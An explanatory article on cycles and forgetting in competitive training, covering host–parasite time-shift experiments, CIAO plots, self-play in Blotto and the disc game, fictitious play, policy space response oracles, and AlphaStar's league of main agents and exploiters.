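A time-shift experiment avoids the problem by holding one side fixed and testing it against opponents from its past, present and future. If both sides are accumulating improvements, a population should do best against old opponents, which have not adapted to it, and worst against future ones, which have. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* describes this pattern in bacteria evolving alongside viruses in the laboratory. The bacteria were most resistant to the ancestral virus and least resistant to viruses from 15 bacterial generations later.

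A 2007 study of a Belgian pond by Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues, *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, gave a different result. It examined a water flea, *Daphnia magna*, and a bacterium that infects and sterilises it. The flea's eggs and the parasite's spores can lie dormant in mud for decades. The researchers cut two sediment cores into layers two centimetres thick, each representing two to four years, with the oldest dating back at most 39 years. They revived fleas and parasites from these layers, then exposed each layer's fleas to parasites from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above.

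On average, parasites from the same layer as the fleas infected 65% of them. Older parasites, from the layer below, infected 55%, and later ones, from the layer above, infected 57%. The older parasites' lower rate suggests that parasites adapted to the fleas of their own time. The later parasites' lower rate suggests that they then lost part of that ability as they adapted to the changing flea population, because parasites that had only accumulated improvements would have done at least as well against the older fleas.

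The differences are modest, and the evidence for them is uneven. Contemporary parasites did better than past ones in 10 of 13 comparisons and better than future ones in 11. The pattern was clear in the first core, where the researchers tested three parasite samples per layer. In the second core, they had only one sample per layer, and the average effect was not statistically significant. Each flea population was exposed only to parasites from neighbouring layers, so the experiment could not show whether older types eventually came back.

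Decaestecker and colleagues simulated fleas and parasites in which each type of parasite can infect only the matching type of flea, so common fleas attract more infection and rare ones are safer. The parasites' infectivity against fleas from the more distant past and future rose and fell in a cycle. When each simulated sample covered a single generation, parasites from the near future were the most infectious. Each layer of pond mud mixes 10 to 20 generations of fleas, and averaging over about that many moved the peak to parasites from the present, as in the pond. Averaging over more generations made the pattern fade. The number of generations each sample covers can therefore determine whether a cycle is visible.

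The rate at which parasites infected fleas from their own time showed no overall trend through the cores, but more recent parasites produced steadily more spores and reduced the fleas' fertility more. One trait can progress while another fluctuates, and a single measure of success would hide this.

### Cliff and Miller's plots

In the mid-1990s, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller evolved neural networks that controlled simulated pursuers and evaders, with each population's fitness depending on how it did against the other. If pursuers catch half the evaders throughout a run, both sides may be improving, going in circles, or drifting at random. Cliff and Miller could not determine which from fitness against current rivals, because the rivals were changing too.

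Cliff and Miller's solution, in 1995, was to save the best pursuer and the best evader of every generation. After the run, they matched each saved pursuer against the evader of its own generation and all earlier ones, and did the same for the evaders. For a run of 256 generations, this takes about 33,000 pairings per side. They plotted each result as a shaded square in a grid, with pursuer generations along one axis and evader generations along the other. They called this a CIAO plot, for "current individual versus ancestral opponent". Steady progress should appear as a smooth gradient, because individuals win by more against older opponents. A regular cycle should appear as diagonal stripes, because an individual beats recent opponents, loses to somewhat older ones and beats still older ones again.

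None of the 22 published plots collected in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) showed regular stripes. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten showed an irregular patchwork that Cartlidge and Bullock compare to tartan. Using populations that played rock-paper-scissors, they found that either a cycle with an irregular rhythm or random drift can produce this patchwork.

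Simione and Nolfi report that competitive evolution in simulation most often ends in a cycle, and that the experiments had not produced long-term global progress. One of the studies they cite for the cycles is a 1998 paper by Nolfi and Dario Floreano. Cartlidge and Bullock mention that paper among those that treat tartan plots as support for cycling. The cycles may well have occurred, but the plots alone could not establish that.

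Answering the question requires looking at what the individuals do as well as whether they win. In their simplest experiment, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of 20 players whose genes set the probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors. They marked the generations in which the best player in one population chose rock more than 66% of the time, and those in which the best player in the other chose paper that often. Rock in one population regularly led to paper in the other, and the sequence repeated about every 40 generations.

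## Training against the latest opponent

Cartlidge and Bullock's two populations cycled because each kept adapting to whatever the other was currently playing. Developers often train game-playing programs in a similar way, except that each program plays against a copy of itself. This method, called self-play, was used to train AlphaZero to play chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues describe self-play as a loop that searches for a changed version of the current agent that beats it by some minimum margin, makes that version the current agent, and repeats. The search can use any training method, and the output is the last agent.

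An up-to-date copy of the agent has a practical advantage over a fixed opponent because it is always at the agent's level. The agent learns from how much a small improvement changes its results. Under the Elo formula, an extra rating point adds about 0.14 percentage points to the win rate when the two sides are level. Once the agent leads by 800 points and wins 99% of its games, an extra point adds about one twenty-fifth as much, which leaves almost nothing to learn from.

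The method rests on the assumption that an agent that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. Colonel Blotto, a game that theorists use as a model of election campaigns, shows how this can fail. Each player secretly divides 10 coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Suppose the first generation plays 4-4-2. The second can beat it with 5-5-0, which wins the first two areas. The third can beat that with 6-3-1, which wins the first and third. But 4-4-2 beats 6-3-1 in the second and third areas, so a fourth generation could be identical to the first.

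*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes self-play as extremely effective but warns that it can cycle, with agents forgetting how to handle their earlier versions.

### Splitting a game into two parts

Balduzzi and colleagues split a symmetric zero-sum game into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Each result is a margin, such as the win rate minus 50 percentage points, and an agent's score is its average margin over the whole pool. The transitive part of a result is the difference between the two agents' scores, and the cyclic part is the remainder.

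Suppose the newest of three generations beats the middle one by 10 points, the middle one beats the oldest by 10, and the oldest beats the newest by 4. The average margin against all three generations, counting zero for a generation against itself, is +2 for the newest, 0 for the middle and −2 for the oldest.

| Pairing | Actual margin | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest against middle | +10 | +2 | +8 |
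| Middle against oldest | +10 | +2 | +8 |
| Newest against oldest | −4 | +4 | −8 |

The cyclic part is rock-paper-scissors with a margin of 8 points. The newest generation has the best score and still loses to the oldest.

The split, and so each model's transitive strength, depends on the pool unless the cyclic part is zero. If the pool held ten copies of the oldest generation instead of one, the middle generation would have the highest score (+7.5) and the newest the lowest (−2.5).

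### A run in which every step is a win

Balduzzi and colleagues use the disc game to show self-play failing completely. Each agent is a point on a disc, with coordinates measured from the centre. The result of agent v against agent w is

v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

This is the product of the two agents' distances from the centre and the sine of the angle between them. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) explains that an agent loses to those less than half a turn clockwise from it and beats those less than half a turn counterclockwise. Agents on the same line through the centre tie.

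Suppose the disc has a radius of 1, training starts at the rim, and each generation moves 30 degrees clockwise. The logistic curve converts the results into win rates.

| Generation | Total turn | Win rate against the previous generation | Win rate against generation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30° | 62% | 62% |
| 4 | 90° | 62% | 73% |
| 6 | 150° | 62% | 62% |
| 7 | 180° | 62% | 50% |
| 8 | 210° | 62% | 38% |
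| 10 | 270° | 62% | 27% |
| 13 | 360° | 62% | 50% |

After twelve clear wins in a row, generation 13 is the same as generation 1. Even thorough testing would not reveal the problem during the first half of the cycle, because generation 6 does beat all five of its predecessors.

The agent at the centre ties with everyone, so no opponent can exploit it, and it is the game's Nash equilibrium. Self-play moves away from this equilibrium. If each small training step goes in the direction that improves the result fastest, it is at right angles to the line from the centre, so the agent circles the centre and drifts slightly outwards. If each step is a tenth of the agent's current distance from the centre, the agent is ten times farther out after about 460 steps and a little over seven laps.

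The same rule of play can also produce steady progress, depending on which agents exist. Bertrand and colleagues proved that a disc game is fully cyclic if the agents surround the centre and fully transitive if they all lie to one side of it. In the transitive case, moving clockwise eventually reaches an agent that beats all the others, and self-play stops there. Bertrand and colleagues also showed that any symmetric zero-sum payoff matrix is a sum of disc games, of which at most one is transitive.

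Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with three methods that train on mixtures of stored agents, using Blotto and a related game, differentiable Lotto. The last agent from self-play did worst in both games. They then tested the best mixture of all the agents self-play had produced. This mixture still came last in Lotto, by a smaller margin, but in Blotto it slightly beat two of the three other methods. Self-play had found useful Blotto strategies during training but did poorly largely because it discarded them.

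### Why self-play worked in chess and Go

Czarnecki and colleagues proposed the spinning top to explain why self-play and related methods succeed in games that people actually play. They argue that such games have a strong transitive part, because players improve with practice and experienced players beat beginners. They argue that these games also have many styles of play, each of which does well against some styles and badly against others. Style matters less as skill rises, so the loops narrow at high skill. They also narrow at low skill, because few strategies lose to all the others.

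Czarnecki and colleagues' theorem about long loops concerns how many loops a game contains in total. A game is n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information while both a win and a loss are still possible. They proved that in such a game, strategies that signal their identities can reproduce any table of wins, draws and losses among 2^n strategies.

In Go, each player can use half of the board to send the message. The order in which a player fills 180 points can carry more than 1,000 bits, and either player can still win afterwards because players may resign at any time. Go therefore contains a loop of at least 2^1000 strategies. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough to produce any table of results among 47 strategies, and ten minutes of StarCraft allow at least 36,000 bits. Rock-paper-scissors allows none, since the first move decides the game, but it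 still contains a loop, so the theorem gives only a minimum length.

Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove the spinning-top shape. It shows that an enormous number of loops exist, but not how common they are among strong players.

### How many opponents are enough

Czarnecki and colleagues studied a simplified game to work out what the shape would mean for training. The game's strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so loops occur only within a layer. The layers widen from the bottom to the middle, then narrow towards the top.

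Training keeps a fixed number of opponents and repeatedly replaces one of them with a new strategy that beats them all. Suppose the strongest layer reached so far consists of rock, paper and scissors. If training stores only one opponent, it can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Storing all three prevents this cycle because no strategy in that layer beats them all, so the next strategy must come from a higher layer.

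Czarnecki and colleagues proved that training in this way reaches the top if it stores at least as many opponents as there are strategies in the strongest layer reached so far. If training has not yet passed the widest layer, the guarantee requires as many opponents as that layer contains. Fewer may be enough. In the rock-paper-scissors layer, for example, two stored opponents would be enough. If every layer contains only one strategy, training needs only one opponent and is the same as self-play.

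On this account, a program that starts high on the spinning top needs few opponents. It can start there by looking ahead through possible moves or by learning first from human games, since both make weak and eccentric strategies less likely to appear. This explanation is plausible for chess and Go but hard to check. Measuring the layers of a real game would require going through every possible line of play, which would be enough to solve the game.

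### Looking for the shape in nine games

Real strategies do not form neat layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues used a looser grouping called Nash clustering. They computed the equilibrium mixture for a sample of strategies, took the strategies in that mixture as the top cluster, removed them, and repeated this with the rest. A large cluster means many strategies at that level are needed to cover one another's weaknesses.

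For most of the games, they sampled strategies by running standard search programs at many depths and with different random seeds. They also included programs designed to lose. This gave about 1,000 agents per game, a tiny sample even for noughts and crosses, which has more than 10^567 distinct strategies. The StarCraft agents came from the training of AlphaStar, which the next section covers.

In all nine games, the clusters were largest among agents of medium strength and smaller among weaker and stronger ones. In Blotto, however, the clusters kept growing as play improved. The pattern in the other games is somewhat uncertain because Czarnecki and colleagues chose the agents by adjusting search programs, which they note does not guarantee even coverage. They also used only a 3 × 3 board for Go.

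They then simulated training within each sample. Starting with the weakest agents, they repeatedly replaced the oldest stored opponent with an agent that beat the stored group on average. With small groups, training cycled in every real game. With groups above a critical size, it reached the strongest agents in almost all cases. In the disc game, no group size prevented cycling.

Two features of the simulation may explain why small groups failed in it even though self-play succeeded in chess and Go. The simulation always picked the weakest agent that met the requirement, whereas real training may find one that wins by much more. The simulation also started at the bottom of the spinning top, so it had to pass through the widest part.

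### Human chess

Search programs may not play like people, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human games. They drew on more than a billion records from the chess sites Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, sampling 120,000 games a month from Lichess. They divided players into narrow rating bands and treated each band as one strategy. Each entry in their payoff matrix is the average result between two bands, with each band playing both white and black.

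In every year from 2013 to 2020, Nash clusters were largest and three-way loops most numerous at ratings of about 1300 to 1700. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that the many loops may be one reason why players get stuck at these ratings. However, most players are rated in this range, so the overlap is weak evidence that loops are a cause. In a training simulation like the one above, players trained against groups of 50 or more stored opponents reached the top ratings.

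A rating band is an odd kind of strategy because it averages over players with very different styles. Loops between neighbouring bands could also be noise. If two bands are 20 points apart, the higher one should score about 53%, but it would still win fewer than half of 100 decisive games about a quarter of the time. Where two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues used the Elo prediction instead. Elo predictions cannot form loops, and missing pairings are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where players are scarce. Using these predictions could therefore produce some of the narrowing at both ends.

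Bertrand and colleagues compared individual players instead of rating bands. They used 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, the largest component of the results was fully transitive. StarCraft tournament results were less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The chess result supports the idea that cycles are rare among strong players, although smaller cyclic components could still exist, and frequent opponents may not be typical.

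When cycles are mild and training is limited, it may be better to concentrate on the latest opponent. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared the two approaches in a card game. With one learning method, agents that trained against their current version scored 90.1%, 64.8% and 43.5% in three tests, while agents that trained against earlier saved versions scored 88.7%, 61.6% and 40.6%. The paper attributes the difference to old versions being less demanding opponents, and leaves open whether their variety would help in longer training.

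These results do not establish that competition outside games has the shape of a spinning top. The hypothesis concerns games that people enjoy because practice improves their play, and other contests, such as Blotto, can have a different shape. The theorems also assume that both sides choose from the same strategies, which is not true of attackers and defenders. When a judge picks the better of two answers, the theory does not guarantee that loops become rarer as the answers improve.

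### Language models that play themselves

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained the language model GPT-3.5 on a negotiation game. Two players discuss how to divide a few books, hats and balls, which are worth different amounts to each player. Each player then privately submits a list of the items it expects to receive. If the two lists do not add up to the full set, neither player gets any items.

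In each round, the model played 500 games against itself and then trained on the conversations that earned above-average rewards. The reward had three versions. In the cooperative version, each player earned the sum of both scores. In the semi-competitive version, each earned its own score. In the strictly competitive version, each earned its own score minus the other's, which made the game zero-sum.

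Over ten rounds, the average self-play score rose from 0.7 to 12.1 in the cooperative version and from 0.4 to 5.8 in the semi-competitive one. Much of this gain carried over to games with people, where scores rose from 4.6 to as much as 11.6 in the cooperative version and from 0.8 to 4.9 in the semi-competitive one.

Under strictly competitive training, the models got better at reaching agreements with themselves but did not improve against a separate model, GPT-4. In preliminary games with people, they failed to reach an agreement about 95% of the time. They had learned to submit the items that the other player should receive, rather than their own. Suppose there are three books, two hats and a ball, and the players agree that the model gets two books and the ball. The model submits one book and two hats. A copy with the same habit submits two books and the ball, so the lists still add up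 to the full set. A person also submits one book and two hats, so the lists don't add up and the deal fails.

This is overfitting to the current opponent, but not evidence of a loop. The habit fails against outsiders because it works only when both players share it. Liao and colleagues attribute it to a shortage of useful examples, since few strictly competitive games ended in an agreement with a positive reward. They had already loosened their filter to include agreements that earned zero.

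In the semi-competitive game, self-play scores can also fail to reflect a decline in play against people. In one experiment, the model trained first on games generated by GPT-4 and then on games it played against itself. Between the second and third rounds of self-play, its score against itself fell from 5.8 to 5.6, while its score against people fell from 5.8 to 3.6. Two similar experiments showed much smaller declines.

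More recent work has had better results with zero-sum games. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides and learned continuously. After 400 training steps, a small model's average on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Its win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 18.7% to 59.5% across six games, three of which it had not trained on. An instruction-trained model without this self-play won 57.6%, so ordinary training could have produced much of the gain in play.

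Liu and colleagues also matched the model against its version from 16 steps earlier. It won 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. They reasonably take these steady figures as a sign that self-play kept providing a suitable challenge, but either progress or cycling could produce them. If the model won 51.7% of games against its predecessor in each of the 24 16-step intervals and the gains added up, the last version would beat the first about 84% of the time. In a disc game, the same series of narrow wins could return the model to its starting strategy. The results against Gemini rule out a complete lack of progress, but they do not test whether the model forgot how to beat its earlier versions.

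Testing agents against a single group of opponents can be misleading, as *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) found in another card game. One training recipe reserved a minimum share of games for fixed opponents instead of saved versions of the agents. Its agents did best against two outside opponents, both language models, holding them to an average score of 7.3%, compared with 11.6% to 14.8% for the other recipes. But when 20 trained agents played one another, the three from this recipe ranked 17.7th on average. The recipe that did best in that playoff had an average rank of 5.4 and came second against the language models. The size of the reversal is uncertain because only three agents were trained with the first recipe.

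### Failures that have other causes

Self-play can also break down because of how a model learns. In noughts and crosses, the first player has an advantage, so winning as the first player means less than winning as the second. Liu and colleagues therefore compared each result with the average for the same game and role. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

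*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that a model learns no strategy when training scores the same answer once as each player and puts both scores in the same comparison group. In a zero-sum game, a reward of +1 in one role means −1 in the other, so the update that makes the answer more likely exactly cancels the one that makes it less likely. Using separate copies of the model for the two roles avoids the problem.

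Researchers also use the term self-play for training in which a model sets problems and then learns to solve them. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports a form of cycling in such training. The problem-setter has to vary its questions within each batch, but it can return to questions from earlier batches. Different wording can also hide the fact that problems require the same reasoning. This cycle is in the training material and can occur without a loop in which one version beats another.

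Such training often collapses after early gains. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a study that identifies two safeguards against this: controlling which examples enter the training data, and tying the reward to something outside the model. According to the study, training normally collapses if either safeguard fails. The survey also reports that long conversations between copies of a language model drift towards the same few states, whatever topic they began with.

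## Training against earlier opponents: fictitious play and the AlphaStar league

An agent trained by self-play can forget how to beat old opponents because it stops playing against them. Developers can counter this by saving earlier versions of the agent and continuing to train against them. The oldest method of this kind is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951 as a way to compute a Nash equilibrium. In every round, each player counts how often the opponent has used each strategy so far and plays the best response to that mixture.

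### Why the average settles

Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out what happens in rock-paper-scissors when both players start with rock. They choose rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on, with each run two rounds longer than the last. After 900 rounds, each player has chosen rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times.

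The latest move never settles. The last 59 of those 900 rounds are all scissors, and an outsider who noticed this would win every game with rock. But each run of the same move takes up a smaller share of the history than the one before, so the average mix of moves approaches equal thirds. The best reply to the average of the first 900 rounds wins 51.1% of the time, counting a draw as half a win, and this falls to 50.1% after 90,000 rounds.

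The reason is clear from each strategy's running score, which is the total it would have earned against everything the opponent has played, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Each player always picks the strategy with the highest score. While both players choose rock, rock's score doesn't change because rock ties with itself, but paper's score rises by one each round. When paper's score overtakes rock's, both players switch to paper. The highest score therefore rises only when the lead changes, and by at most one point. Lead changes become rarer as the runs lengthen, so after t rounds the highest score is only about two thirds of the square root of t. Dividing that score by t gives the amount per round that a best response would gain against the opponent's average play. This gain shrinks towards zero, so the average play approaches an equilibrium, which is a mixture against which nobody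 can gain.

A player who answered only the opponent's latest move would also use each option a third of the time, but this matches the equilibrium only because the game is symmetric. If rock's win over scissors counted double, the equilibrium would be half paper and a quarter each of rock and scissors. The player would still rotate evenly through all three, whereas the average of fictitious play would approach the equilibrium.

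Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average of past play in fictitious play converges to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found non-zero-sum variants of rock-paper-scissors in which it fails to converge, and *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) reproduced the failure by computer. Players repeat each strategy in runs that grow exponentially, so each run is long enough relative to all earlier play to keep the average swinging. The same thing happens in a rock-paper-scissors population when losses outweigh gains.

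Robinson's theorem guarantees that fictitious play converges, but not that it does so at a useful speed. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the distance from equilibrium always shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Wang disproved this with a game that gives each player ten strategies and is built around three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long time before moving to the next, and the links between the copies undo much of the earlier progress.

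Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that convergence can be even slower. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they constructed a game in which the distance to equilibrium shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/k), where t is the number of rounds. In their game for k = 5, which has 31 strategies per player, getting ten times closer to equilibrium takes about 100,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times as many in rock-paper-scissors. These games would not arise by chance, but they show that a long history of opponents does not guarantee that training will get near equilibrium in a reasonable time.

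### From single moves to trained agents

Fictitious self-play applies the same idea to neural networks. Each new agent trains against all the saved agents, chosen with equal probability, and then joins them. Robinson's theorem does not fully apply, because training finds only an approximate best response. The theorem is also about the average iterate, the mixture of all the models a run produced, while developers usually release the last iterate, the final model. In rock-paper-scissors, the last iterate of fictitious play is always a single move, which loses to one of the earlier models.

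Choosing opponents with equal probability also wastes many games on much weaker ones, from which the agent learns little, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* points out.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a more general method called Policy Space Response Oracles. A policy is an agent's complete rule for choosing moves, and an oracle is any procedure that finds a good response. The method starts with a small set of policies and plays them against each other to fill in a payoff matrix. A rule chosen by the developer turns this matrix into a mixture of opponents. Training then produces a new policy that does well against the mixture. The new policy joins the set, the program plays the missing matches, and the process repeats.

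Several older methods differ only in the mixture of opponents they train against. Self-play puts all the weight on the agent currently learning. Another method puts it all on the latest saved policy, so each new policy trains only against its predecessor. Fictitious play weights every saved policy equally, and double oracle takes its weights from the Nash equilibrium of the current payoff matrix.

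Double oracle can be much quicker than fictitious play. If the set contains only rock, both methods add paper. The equilibrium of a game with only rock and paper is to play paper every time, so double oracle then adds scissors. The set now contains all three moves, and the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. Fictitious play instead responds to an even mix of rock and paper, so it adds paper again. Under Wang's rule for ties, it adds paper three times in total before it adds scissors. Lanctot and colleagues mention this repetition as a weakness of fictitious play.

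Double oracle has the opposite weakness. Once paper is in the set, rock gets no weight, so the new policy trains only against paper and loses to rock. In this small game the method recovers at the next step, but in a large game training may end before it does. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as overfitting to the equilibrium of an incomplete game. Lanctot and colleagues guard against it by giving every saved policy a minimum probability of selection.

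With exact best responses, double oracle reaches an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game, but it may have to add every strategy first, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. In large games it is also hard to know when to stop, because a search that finds no better response may have missed one. The same problem arises in AlphaStar.

Archives of past strategies are older than deep learning. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, researchers who evolved competing populations built them to deal with cycles and forgetting. One of them, Nash memory, dates from 2003 and kept the strategies that made up the equilibrium found so far.

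### Three kinds of agent in the AlphaStar league

AlphaStar is a program that the AI company DeepMind trained to play StarCraft II, a game in which two players build economies and armies while seeing only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind drew AlphaStar's training opponents from a league, a growing set of current and past agents.

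Twelve agents trained at once in the AlphaStar league for 44 days. StarCraft II has three races with different units, and the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. Each agent began as a copy of a network trained to imitate human games. The agents regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league, which grew to almost 900 players.

The AlphaStar league was designed to produce its main agents. Each main agent played 35% of its games in self-play against the current main agents and 50% against saved versions of every type of agent in the league. It played the other 15% against past main exploiters and earlier main agents that it could no longer beat. When there were no such opponents, it played these games in self-play too.

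Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. A trick that worked against one opponent was enough, even if the exploiter was not strong in general. A main exploiter that was winning less than 20% of its games could practise against earlier, easier versions of the main agents. It joined the league when it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or when its time ran out. Its learner then restarted from the agent originally trained to imitate human play.

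League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could counter. They trained against all the saved players and joined the league on similar terms, but with only a 25% chance of restarting. Main agents never restarted. Vinyals and colleagues used the restarts to encourage variety, since an exploiter that restarts may find a different weakness.

### How the league chooses old opponents

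The league does not give all saved players equal time. If x is the learner's win rate against an opponent, the default rule picks that opponent with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)^p

A larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Vinyals and colleagues call this prioritized fictitious self-play. An alternative weight, x(1 − x), favours opponents near the learner's own level. They used it for main exploiters and struggling main agents.

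The table shows how three rules would divide a learner's games among four saved opponents, with p = 2.

| Win rate against opponent | Equal weights | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 0.3% | 8% |
| 80% | 25% | 4% | 26% |
| 50% | 25% | 27% | 40% |
| 20% | 25% | 69% | 26% |

With equal weights, a learner can keep a high average win rate while always losing to a rare opponent. Suppose the league holds 99 opponents that the learner beats 95% of the time and one exploiter that it never beats. Equal weights give the exploiter 1% of the games, and learning to beat it every time would raise the average by only one percentage point. The squared weights give the exploiter about 80% of the games until the learner starts to beat it.

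The learner plays no training games against an opponent it always beats. If it later forgot how to beat that opponent, its training games would not show this. The league therefore ran evaluation matches on separate machines to keep the win rates up to date, so that any opponent the learner had stopped beating reliably could return to training.

The rule is still used outside video games. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a remedy for both forgetting and games wasted on badly matched opponents.

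### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment with one race, one map and main agents only. They rated the resulting agents by Elo against a fixed set of test opponents. To measure forgetting, they took the current agent's lowest win rate against any past version and averaged it over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against its own past |
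|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half prioritized past | 1,540 | 71% |

Pure self-play produced a strong agent, but typically at least one of its ancestors could beat it. Such a loss would complete a cycle if every version also beat the one before it, but the 46% alone does not show that they did. The lowest of many estimated win rates tends to be too low by chance, but this bias applies to all four methods and is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

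The agents that trained only against past versions could still beat them but improved slowly. The pure self-play agent would win more than four games in five against the agent that treated all past versions equally. Weak ancestors are also easier to beat, so the 69% is not evidence that the latter agent is robust more broadly.

Mixing the two kinds of opponent removed most of the forgetting without reducing strength. The mixed method's lead of 21 Elo points over pure self-play amounts to only two or three percentage points of win rate, so the main reason to use it is the reduction in forgetting shown in the second column of figures.

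Exploiters increased strength more. Adding main exploiters to the mixed method raised the main agent's Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues also measured relative population performance, the expected result when two populations each use their equilibrium mixture of agents. This rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%, which suggests that the league became much harder to exploit.

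This comparison favours the exploiters in two ways. Exploiters also have to be trained, so each fuller league used more computing in total. The test opponents also included 20 league exploiters from a full AlphaStar run, which resemble opponents that only the fullest league had practised against. These points don't negate the gain, but it might have been smaller against an unrelated set of opponents.

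### Whether the full league went in circles

The best evidence comes from a tournament among all the players saved from the full league. Vinyals and colleagues computed the league's Nash equilibrium at successive points in training and found most of the weight on recent players. Old players would have regained weight if old strategies had kept coming back into favour. One player, created on day 20, stayed in the equilibrium for five days, until newer agents completely dominated it.

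Newer main agents also consistently beat older ones. The tournament contained about 3 million three-way loops in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time, but only about 200 of them contained only main agents. These raw counts exaggerate the contrast, because many more trios included an exploiter. The 900 players form about 121 million possible trios, and about 2.5% of those were loops. Even if only one player in ten was a main agent, loops would still have been about 15 times rarer among main agents than among other trios.

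The league therefore contained an enormous number of loops while its main agents improved steadily. Loops among exploiters are expected because these agents specialize and restart often. However, the count excludes weaker loops, and the main agents could still share a weakness that no player in the league had found.

League training does not produce such an orderly result in every game. In the card game of *Alpha-Kitten*, 15% of the trios among the 20 best agents formed loops, whereas 25% would if a coin toss decided every pairing. One agent ranked first by total games won but only eighth by the number of opponents it beat. The 15% figure is not directly comparable with AlphaStar's, because the card game involves much more luck and the count seems to include narrow margins.

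Vinyals and colleagues offered two further signs of growing robustness. Main exploiters did worse as training went on, and main agents did better against 17 test strategies they had not trained against. The first sign is ambiguous, since an exploiter can fail because few weaknesses remain or because it has become bad at finding them.

### What people found that the exploiters missed

AlphaStar also played people under anonymous accounts on StarCraft II's official online service, which chose its opponents. It ranked above 99.8% of active players with each of the three races. Its final versions won 25 of 30 games with one race and 18 of 30 with each of the others. These games measure how well AlphaStar does against strangers but, as Vinyals and colleagues note, not directly how easily someone could exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

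*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports, from a review of the published recordings, that some strong players beat AlphaStar easily with uncommon strategies. One was the cannon rush, in which a player builds defensive cannons beside the opponent's base early in the game. Vinyals and colleagues had listed a cannon rush among the strategies in their own robustness test. Evidently, testing against an agent's version of a strategy can be a poor substitute for testing against a skilled person's.

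Huang and colleagues reproduced AlphaStar's league with less computing power and found that its exploiters became ineffective late in training. They suggest that an exploiter that starts from imitating human play and searches freely is unlikely to find a flaw in an already strong opponent. Their system, ROA-Star, keeps some such exploiters and adds others that each practise a specific strategy from human games until their next reset.

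Some of the added exploiters start from the latest main agent, refine a strategy that already wins often for it, and look for mistakes in the detailed control of units. Others start from an agent trained to imitate human play and practise strategies that the main agent carries out badly. They earn a reward for each building or unit they produce in the right order, until their first mistake. ROA-Star agents also learn to predict what the opponent is building and earn a reward for scouting that improves the prediction.

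After ten days of training on equal hardware, Huang and colleagues tested both systems' main agents against every saved model from both leagues. ROA-Star won 84% of its games on average, and the rebuilt AlphaStar won 70%. These averages hide a much larger difference against each system's most difficult opponent. ROA-Star won 44% of those games, and AlphaStar won 1%.

The new exploiters account for only part of the improvement. In a separate comparison of main agents after five days of training, the lowest win rate was 6% for the rebuilt AlphaStar and 50% for the complete new system. It was about 20% with either the new exploiters alone or opponent prediction alone, and 12% with exploiters that practised randomly chosen strategies. The AlphaStar in these tests was a reproduction trained briefly on a single map, so the 1% figure does not describe the original program after 44 days of training.

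Huang and colleagues then ran a test that AlphaStar's evaluation had left out, in which three professional players each played 20 games against a ROA-Star agent trained for 50 days. The researchers encouraged the players to try different ways to find the agent's weaknesses. The agent led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played. It finished with 12 wins against one player and 10 against each of the other two.

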